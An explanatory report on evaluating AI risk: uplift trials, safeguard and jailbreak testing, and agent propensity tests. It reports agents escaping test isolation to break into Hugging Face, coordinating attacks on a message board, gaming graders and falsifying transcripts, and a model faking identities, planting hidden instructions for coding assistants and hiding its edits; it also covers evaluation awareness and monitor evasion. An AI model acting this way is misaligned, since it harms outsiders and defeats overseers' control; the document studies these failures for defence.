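Cost is a smaller obstacle than it appears. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, puts its cost at $1.9 million. The same post estimates that LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. At the trial's average of about $12,400 per participant, a trial with 500 people would cost $6.2 million, but the actual figure would probably be lower because most of the costs are fixed. The trial took four people more than a year, and skilled staff were harder to find than money.

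The ethical limits are harder to overcome. Participants in the laboratory trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately. Even a large uplift would therefore not have shown that a novice could make a dangerous virus, and the null result provides no evidence about whether AI helps with the stages the trial left out. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring how similar tasks are to each other and checking whether uplift on one predicts uplift on others like it. Researchers can check this on harmless tasks, but they would still have to judge whether the results extend to the dangerous one.

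Results also go out of date quickly. Developers released four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that developers use for each release. This makes sense if a company can tighten its safeguards after a trial shows that its model helps people cause harm. It helps little with open-weight models, which nobody can recall. The success rate without AI should stay valid longer than the other findings, and experts disagreed widely about that rate before this trial.

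Another objection is that novices are poor stand-ins for skilled attackers. A state weapons programme already has people who can culture cells, and AI might help them in other ways, such as with new designs. The evidence on who gains most is mixed. In RAND's trial, novices gained more than technical participants, but IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports the opposite from a hacking competition with 1,078 teams. Teams with AI agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as teams without them, and among elite teams the figure was up to 4.1 times. Hack The Box, the company that published the results, did not assign AI at random, so the best-prepared teams may have been quicker to adopt it. Still, a null result for novices is weak evidence that AI would not help experts. Trials with experts would be harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit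 and success at original research is hard to score.

### Faster substitutes

Trials are slow, so evaluators rely mostly on quicker methods, such as comparing a model's answers with those of experts. According to METR, developers could for a time treat below-expert scores as a sign of low risk, because a model that knows less than a specialist is unlikely to replace one. That stopped working in early 2025, when o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices with access to o3 and similar models later showed no significant gain on the core laboratory tasks. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate further, but poor evidence of how much a novice could do.

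Computer-based tasks with human participants are a better substitute when the harmful work is digital or when planning is the main obstacle. They can mislead about hands-on work, as the contrast between the two biology studies shows. If an agent can complete the whole task, testing it without human participants may be enough. RAND did this for less than the price of a textbook. The trial with people was still useful in that case because it showed how rarely people succeeded without the agent.

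Small pilots can also help, even if they cannot establish how large the uplift is. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that was too small to produce a significant result, but by watching novices work with ChatGPT, the researchers identified points where controls might hinder misuse without blocking legitimate work.

Vaccaro and colleagues go further and propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to past trials. Developers would then need new trials only when the predicted uplift crossed a set limit. There are still too few comparable trials to fit such a formula. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of these trials for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, and describe shared libraries of standard tasks as one emerging remedy. If several teams gave the same tasks to people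 using successive models, they would gradually collect the data needed to fit the formula.

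## Testing the safeguards around a deployed model

To test how well safeguards withstand a determined person, evaluators attack the product that customers receive and record which attacks succeed. Neither the laboratory trial nor RAND's hacking trial tested this. A method that gets past safeguards is called a jailbreak, and one that works across a wide range of harmful requests is called a universal jailbreak.

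### The layers

| Layer | What it does | What it has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Keep banned users from returning, and can reserve risky uses for approved customers | Who the customer is |
| Trained refusals | The model itself declines harmful requests | The conversation |
| Input and output filters | Smaller AI models block harmful requests and answers | The text of the request or answer |
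| Usage monitoring | Finds patterns of misuse, which can lead to a ban or a report to the police | The account's history |
| Quick repair | Staff retrain the model and filters after someone finds a jailbreak | Known jailbreaks |

Anthropic has published results for one model with and without some of its outer safeguards. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same trained network with fewer safeguards, to a few vetted partners. When Fable 5's filters detect a cybersecurity task, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 at skills such as writing exploits, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. The filters therefore work on undisguised requests, but these results do not show whether they work on disguised ones, which is harder to determine.

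### From a stated requirement to a retest

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out five steps. Developers state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, describe the safeguards they plan to use, gather evidence that these work, plan regular retests, and decide whether all of this is enough. The institute wants outsiders to gather or check some of the evidence.

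Testing safeguards starts with defining what counts as a failure. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups. The model's filters should always block work such as writing ransomware. They should also block exploit development and penetration testing, which security professionals do every day, until Anthropic has better ways to confirm who is asking. They may allow lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, and they should allow ordinary debugging.

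Testers can run fixed sets of harmful requests, but these don't adapt when a filter blocks them, as skilled people do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) recommends hiring contractors with a record of defeating safeguards and paying them a bonus for each success. The contractors should own no shares in the developer, since a shareholder gains if the product passes. They should have at least as much information, money and tools as a real attacker would. Testers also need to attack the whole product, because a weakness may lie in the connections between its parts. OpenAI describes working with the US and British government institutes, which attacked its safeguards against biological misuse and tested products from end to end.

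A system that refused everything would pass any test of misuse, so evaluators also have to count the legitimate requests it blocks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines both measures in one index, using four public tests and a fifth that checks whether refusals hold under common attacks. A single index is convenient for buyers, but two products can get the same score even if one allows many more harmful requests and the other blocks many more legitimate ones.

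### A repair and its price

Fable 5 went through most of this procedure in public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government responded with export controls on 12 June, three days after the launch. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

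The headline of Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) is accurate, but it leaves open how much the jailbreak mattered. Anthropic classed it as minor because every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. That is a good argument that the jailbreak gave little uplift, but a less convincing defence of the filters, since Anthropic's own list includes exploit development among the things they should block. Anthropic published the detailed list only after the dispute. An earlier list would have given both sides something to check the incident against.

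Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to the company, US government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure applies to one technique that the developers already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how well the filter would block a new one. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

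The episode led Anthropic and several partners to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, with each level several times worse than the last. Assessors consider how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others could find the technique. The first factor can change even if the model doesn't. A jailbreak that revealed the software flaw Log4Shell would have rated as serious in December 2021, before any tools could find the flaw, but would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it.

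The downside of caution is clearer in biology, where Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new filter passes about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. That figure covers both correct and mistaken blocks, so it is not a false-alarm rate. Anthropic also checked that the filter still "generally" catches harmful requests, but to judge the tradeoff, readers would need to know the share of harmful requests missed before and after the change.

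Users can report wrongful blocks only if they notice them. Anthropic at first hid one set of Fable 5's safeguards, which limited help with developing rival AI models. It later told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make these safeguards visible.

### What gets through, what gets blocked, and at what effort

The simplest measure is the share of harmful requests that the safeguards stop. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's refusals fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. But eight independent attempts at 8.5% each would give an attacker slightly better than even odds of at least one success. These odds don't apply to the whole product, which also uses filters and account bans.

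A low false-alarm rate can also mislead, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a filter stops 95% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It would stop 95 harmful requests and block 9,999 legitimate ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones, so that a slightly disguised harmful request is still likely to be blocked.

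A third measure is the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, which comes closest to what an attacker faces. By the end of 2025 the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the effort required was rising. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart, and the UK government summarises the change as a roughly 40-fold increase, from minutes to several hours. That increase applied to biological misuse, and the institute found that protection varied between companies and kinds of request. In 2026 its experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test.

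In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit research group FAR.AI measures in dollars the effort needed to break a model's safeguards. It ran several hundred thousand automatically generated prompts against four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemistry or hacking. An attacker with FAR.AI's tools could find one that worked in every field for $58 on Grok 4.5 and for under $300 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

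The gap between the models is more informative than the dollar amounts, which assume an attacker with little skill. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. At $14,000, the two strongest models are still within an amateur's reach. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, define a novice as someone with less than $30,000 to spend. Once someone posts a jailbreak online, the cost of finding it no longer matters, at least until the developer fixes the weakness.

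### Layers that fail together

Developers often describe their safeguards as defence in depth, meaning that each layer catches some of what the others miss. Adding layers helps less when they tend to miss the same things.

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests (all the numbers in this example are invented). If their failures were independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, would get past all three. That is ten requests in 10,000. Now suppose that one harmful request in ten is well disguised, and that each layer misses 82% of the disguised requests but only 2% of the others. Each layer still misses 10% overall. But the share that gets past all three is

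**0.1 × 0.82³ + 0.9 × 0.02³ ≈ 5.5%**

That is about 550 requests in 10,000, or 55 times the number you get by multiplying the overall rates. An attacker can also choose to send only disguised requests, and 55% of them would get through.

A fourth filter with the same blind spot would reduce the 5.5% only to 4.5%. An account check that stopped half of the harmful requests, no matter how well they were disguised, would reduce it to 2.8%. The account check is the weaker layer, but it helps more because it relies on different information. Refusals and filters depend on much the same text, and a developer may train them on similar examples, so their failures are likely to overlap. Testers can measure the overlap by sending each request through every layer, even after one has blocked it, and recording which layers fail together.

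### Harmful work in innocent-looking parts

A filter that judges one message at a time may approve every part of a harmful project, because each part looks like ordinary programming or research. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers in biology exploit this similarity between harmful and legitimate work. A test built from single, openly harmful requests would miss this weakness.

Clymer and colleagues therefore let testers split a request however they like and collect material from any number of conversations. Graders then score the assembled result from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). The score measures whether the attacker gets the information, whatever the individual messages looked like.

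Developers can respond by giving the safeguards more information. OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra's safeguards better at considering several conversations together, and trained the model to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high risk. Such measures can burden honest specialists, whose work may look suspicious when considered as a whole. The measures also cover only one company's products. Someone who divides a project among several companies' models leaves each company with a fragment, and can take the most revealing part to the model with the weakest safeguards. Evaluators can cover this case by letting testers use other companies' models as well.

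### From testers' effort to misuse after release

If testers need 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, a developer still has to decide whether the safeguards are strong enough. Clymer and colleagues propose a model that converts the effort needed for a jailbreak into expected harm, using the example of novices who try to cause a large-scale disaster with an AI's help.

Testers first work through a set of harmful requests, and the developer tracks how many they fulfil against the hours they spend. Bans would interrupt the work, so the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to replace it to their hours. A second team estimates that time by trying to get past the account checks. To keep repairs realistic, the developer updates the safeguards every 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. Otherwise a tester could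 use one jailbreak to finish the whole set before any repair.

The result is E(r), the total time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. If someone with an unrestricted model would make Q requests a month, *r* requests represent r/Q months of work. The central assumption is that safeguards only slow people down:

**p_safe(r/Q + E(r)) = p_open(r/Q)**

Here p_open is the chance of success with an unrestricted model after a given time, and p_safe is the chance with safeguards. If a month's work takes four months because of the safeguards, the chance of success after four months is what it would otherwise have been after one. The expected harm per year is again attempts (*a*) times damage per success (D) times the chance of success, now averaged over how long people persist before giving up, f(t):

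**R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

Subtracting the risk that would exist without the AI gives the harm that the product adds.

In the following invented example, evading the safeguards takes three months for every month of useful work.

| Length of attempt | Attempts per year | Success without AI | With unrestricted AI | With safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 75 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 4 months | 20 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
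| 16 months | 5 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected successes per year | – | 0.07 | 1.05 | 0.14 |

If each success causes $100 million of harm, the unrestricted AI adds $98 million of expected harm a year and the safeguarded one adds $7 million. Most of the remaining risk comes from the five people who persist for 16 months.

The result depends heavily on how E(r) grows. Suppose instead that an attacker needs three months to find one universal jailbreak, which then works on every request and is never patched. The four-month attempts fare the same as before. But the 16-month attempts now include 13 months of useful work, and if their chance of success is 8%, expected successes rise to 0.44 a year. The added harm is then $37 million, more than five times as much, although the attacker takes just as long to get the first month's worth of requests answered. A developer who reports only the hours needed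 to find the first universal jailbreak leaves out this difference.

Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release, with developers given a month to repair any weakness that would push risk over the threshold. In their simulation, which uses illustrative inputs, a universal jailbreak takes three months to raise risk that far because novices need time to use it. If the repair fails, the developer can restrict access. Developers can also delay a release. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

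The one-month grace period would not help against a harm that takes only a few days or a handful of requests, and Clymer and colleagues do not solve such cases. They also concede that the inputs are highly uncertain, since experts have to estimate how many people will try and how long they will persist. Cautious estimates at every step could make a safe product look dangerous. Their risk model also covers only novices. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, who could hire their own experts to look for jailbreaks. For an AI model that capable, a low estimate for novices would leave out much of the risk.

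### Models that anyone can download

Most of the layers run on the developer's computers, so whoever downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filters, account checks and monitoring. Further training can weaken the refusals, and repairs don't reach copies that people already have. In the effort model, evasion becomes close to a one-time effort, and one person can do the work for everybody by sharing the altered weights.

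The remaining safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, either by removing it from the training data or by trying to erase it after training. Clymer and colleagues describe current methods of erasing it as fragile. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an October 2026 study of data filtering in open-weight protein models. Filtering was effective and selective, but its effects did not necessarily survive further training.

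A test of an open-weight model should therefore include an attempt to train the missing capability back in, and should record the time, data and computing power this takes. If retraining takes few resources, the developer has to argue that the unrestricted model is acceptable, perhaps because society has become harder to harm. Defenders might make cyberattacks less harmful, for example, by using AI to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers reach them.

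## How agents behave under test, and how tests are contained

Filters and account bans mostly guard against misuse by people. An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for, for example by attacking a computer outside its task because that looks like the quickest way to finish. The AI Security Institute considers a model's propensity for such behaviour significantly harder to measure than its capability, because a test has to show whether the model will misbehave given the chance. Two of the best-documented cases come from July 2026, and in both the evaluators were trying to measure something else.

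### Building a propensity test

Suppose the shop wants to know whether its agent lies about refunds. The evaluators write an ordinary task, such as clearing 20 complaints by the end of the day, and set the payment system to reject one refund. The agent can report the failure, or it can mark the refund as paid and clear the queue. The evaluators leave both options out of the instructions, because a hint would make this a test of obedience.

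The evaluators run the task many times, since an agent that lies in one run out of 30 will probably look honest in the first ten. Then they change one feature at a time. If the agent makes a false report in 12 of 100 runs with the deadline and 3 of 100 without it, the deadline probably matters. If they had also reworded the complaint, they wouldn't know which change was responsible.

Finally, testers read the transcripts to find out why the agent acted as it did. It may have lied, or it may have misread a message from the payment tool that a careful person would also have misread. Transcripts can also explain good behaviour. If an agent never found out how to mark a refund as paid, its failure to do so isn't evidence of restraint, and it might lie once it learned the software.

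Capability tests can reveal propensities too, if someone reads the transcripts. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they bypassed the controls isolating them, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

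OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered one another through an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack.

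The attack began with tasks that the agents could not solve. The benchmark has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon found how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that a grader would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so these efforts did not raise their scores.

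OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions as a primary cause of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI also notes that many agents continued the attack days after they had the correct flag, which supports Wijk and colleagues' view.

Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One described it as "potentially outside intended scope" but carried on for the sake of the goal. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% joined in, which Wijk and colleagues attribute partly to a general inclination to help other agents. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Tests of each agent alone would not have revealed this influence, so evaluators have to test a company's agents together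 to find out how they will behave as a group.

OpenAI also looked for causes in training and found that attempts to probe the environment's limits became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training had reinforced them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several earlier signs. One internal team had noticed the agents' messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not know what the messages meant.

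The investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may be too charitable. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that the agents had deliberately falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious trials of this technique but could not rule out subtler ones. Transcripts are the main evidence in a propensity test, and they are less reliable if the agents under test can alter them.

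### A real maintainer

UK AISI's incident happened between 25 and 28 July, while the institute was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

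In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project whose maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, was not involved in the test. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the code and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

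Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. That is about one in five, but it is not a reliable estimate of the model's usual rate. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. The fault doesn't explain every case, because Mythos 5 behaved the same way in other runs where it had all the instructions it needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, since the institute had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training.

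*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe. How much the behaviour reveals about the model depends on whether Mythos 5 mistook real people for fictional ones, which the incident alone could not show. During the attack, it had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had made that mistake, better information might have stopped it.

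### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at the institute. They took the run up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and condensed it into a summary, as the scaffold does on long tasks. They removed wording that wrongly described people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications. These stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

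They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated the response to each action, so nothing the model did could affect anyone. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16, for a total of 225 per model. At the same point in the task, they also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

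The clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers but not its behaviour. After about four of them, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays, counting those in which it only prepared the next step. This result gives 95% confidence that the true rate under those conditions is at least 89%.

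The team then added a section instructing the model not to attack, and the number fell to 3 out of 25. The direct order worked far better than the facts had. Three violations of a plain prohibition are still alarming, but an operator would normally put such an order in the system prompt or the request itself, where a model might follow it more reliably.

Mythos 5 was the most persistent model, but across all ten models, 42% of the 2,250 replays continued the attack. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that this would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

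Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion that would let it finish the task shaped how it read the evidence. They listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and Mythos 5 used the most. In 90% of its answers, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was planted, although many human programmers keep such files. Another argument, which was circular, was that a proper exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise.

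All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which the researchers count as evidence of bias. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the maintainer was real, so a model that reached the wrong answer had to argue for a simulation. Repeating the experiment with a simulated maintainer would help show whether Mythos 5 argued as badly for the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

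The change in Mythos 5's answers during the attack is better evidence. The longer it continued, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, even with all 16 clarifications in place. The team used Claude Opus 5 to assess what Mythos 5 had learned along the way. Opus 5 judged that the new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of the 25 replays, and supported a link in only one.

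### A hundred new scenarios

The replays start with the attack already under way, so they test whether a model will stop. To find out how often models would start an attack themselves, the institute generated 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each gave the agent a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it, and included outsiders the agent could attack instead.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for stopping short |
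|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
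| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column, drawn from the models' written reasoning, shows that the two zeros at the bottom mean different things. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed attacks on outsiders but mostly gave up because they looked impractical, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have carried them out. This may partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra. Opus 4.8's rate is probably also too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it ran out of context before the test ended.

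Opus 5 was one of the eight models under test, but it also simulated the outside world and classified the results. Repeating part of the work with another company's model would show whether this affected the results. All the scenarios were hacking challenges, which encourage an agent to look for ways in, so they provide little evidence about how often the same models would deceive someone while booking travel or editing a spreadsheet.

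### When a model suspects a test

On these figures, the newer Claude models look much safer than Mythos 5. But they also far more often raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness, and it can distort results in both directions. The model may behave unusually well if it suspects that someone is checking its conduct, or do things it would otherwise avoid if it takes its surroundings for a simulation where no real people could get hurt.

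Suppose a model recognises a share *w* of its test runs as tests. If it misbehaves at a rate *a* in those runs and at a rate *u* in the rest, then

**observed rate = w × a + (1 − w) × u**

Suppose a new model recognises 95% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 20% of the rest. Its observed rate of misbehaviour will be 1%. An older model that never recognises a test and also misbehaves 20% of the time will show a rate of 20%. The new model will look 20 times safer, although both might behave the same way in real use, where neither has reason to suspect a test.

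For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues are not confident that better alignment explains the improvement in the newer Claude models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or evaluation awareness caused the improvement. Training may have made the models both more careful and better at spotting tests, and the 100 scenarios cannot separate the two effects.

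GPT-6 Astra shows the opposite distortion. In 89% of its 300 runs, its reasoning included a correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. About 33 runs had no such statement, and the model attacked in about 96 of the 300. Anywhere from none to all of the 33 could have been attacks, so these figures don't show how the model behaves when it believes its surroundings are real. The institute could report the attack rate separately for runs with and without this statement, though 33 runs would give only a rough estimate.

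Evaluators mostly detect awareness by searching a model's written reasoning or by asking the model afterwards what the test was for. These methods can give very different results. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when asked, it identified the test as an alignment test 45% of the time. The low figure may miss suspicions that the model never wrote down, and the high one may include guesses that the question prompted. Reading the reasoning may also become less reliable. OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

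The institute recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated. The summer's incidents support this, because models attacked real targets after wrongly calling them simulated. An agent that attacks only targets it believes are fictional is still dangerous if it mistakes real targets for fictional ones. No equivalent argument applies to good behaviour, so evaluation awareness weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones.

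### More realistic scenarios

One remedy is to build tests from real work. Evaluators can take a record of an agent doing an ordinary job, cut it off partway through, add an opportunity to misbehave, and let the agent continue in a simulation. Everything before the cut is real, including the untidy files and half-finished tasks that invented scenarios tend to lack.

The rate during real work also provides a standard of comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models expressed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic, where they were doing actual work. A convincing test should produce a similar rate. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 89% is more than a hundred times higher, although the two figures come from different models and settings.

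The institute built its replays this way, from the transcript of a real incident, but GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulation so often that the researchers left the model out of their main analysis. Although the history was real, a simulator still had to invent everything that happened next, and a capable agent can check whether the details are consistent.

Records of past work may also contain private information, and they cover only what people have already asked agents to do. Few include a chance to cause serious harm, so evaluators have to add one, and the addition may be the least convincing part of the test. As models get better at spotting these additions, evaluators have to make test environments more realistic, and the most realistic environments are real systems that people are using.

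### Realism against containment

UK AISI had accepted that tradeoff when it gave its agents internet access. The risk had seemed tolerable with earlier models, and the institute concedes that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October, UK AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs evaluations.

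Under the plans in the incident report, evaluators must justify internet access for each test, and network controls limit what an agent can reach. New monitoring is meant to flag or block actions while a test is running, whereas in July the agents acted against outsiders for up to three days before an alarm went off. Designers also check that each task can be solved within the rules, because tasks that seemed impossible contributed to both incidents.

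That last check is harder to apply to the most demanding tests. A benchmark of only tasks that someone has already solved may soon be too easy, and Zero Energy's network has, by design, no planted route into it. Evaluators could instead give agents an acceptable way to stop, such as reporting that a task looks impossible, and credit them for using it correctly. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared to have no solution.

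Whether a monitor catches an incident also depends on what it checks. Unusual network traffic alerted UK AISI, and unusual account activity alerted OpenAI; neither discovery came from reading the agents' reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would probably have missed one of the company's incidents because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate. A monitor that compares each connection with a list of permitted destinations doesn't use the agent's explanation, so a bad argument can't change the result.

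OpenAI's response relied more on isolation. In August it announced more isolated test environments, restrictions on internet access and tighter control over model weights, along with more computing power for monitoring. In November it reported that it trains its frontier models without live internet access. But many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were also supposed to be offline, so a rule against internet access works only if the barriers that enforce it hold.

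Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which a misconfigured environment, run by another company, accidentally gave Claude models internet access. In a related analysis, Anthropic explains that the instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. An accidental connection may be more dangerous than a deliberate one, because the model has been told that nothing it attacks is real and evaluators are less likely to watch for traffic they think is impossible.

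Some capability tests can be run offline with fairly little effect on the results. An agent without internet access may score lower than it would in real use, because it can't look up documentation or download new tools as a human attacker can. But evaluators can supply common tools and manuals in advance, and if the objective lies inside the simulated network, the agent may need little else. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy offline in every run they completed. To estimate how much the lack of internet access lowers scores, evaluators could test an older, weaker model with and without a tightly controlled connection, although a stronger model might make better use of the internet.

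Propensity tests lose more from isolation, because an offline agent has no strangers to deceive. UK AISI first saw an agent use social engineering against real people in July, when its agents could reach some. Offline evaluators have to simulate the strangers, which gives the model more signs that it may be in a test and a sound reason to conclude that nobody will be hurt. Isolation also does not remove every clue about who is running the test. In April 2026, the institute reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the organisation by name, along with one of its human operators, despite precautions.

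Even so, the institute is right to put containment first. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. People whom an agent can reach through a live connection have not agreed to take part, and the maintainer in July had to spot the malicious code without knowing that a test was under way. Evaluators can recover some of the realism lost to containment by monitoring agents in ordinary use, where the work is real and the operator can limit what each agent can access.

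## Assessing AI use inside the companies that build it

Staff at AI companies use new models as agents to write code and do research, often long before release. The risks of this internal deployment depend on how the company uses and oversees the model as much as on the model itself. Suppose one company has an engineer approve each code change the model proposes, while another lets the same model alter the software that trains its next model, and nobody there regularly reads the record of what it did. A test of the model alone would give both companies the same score.

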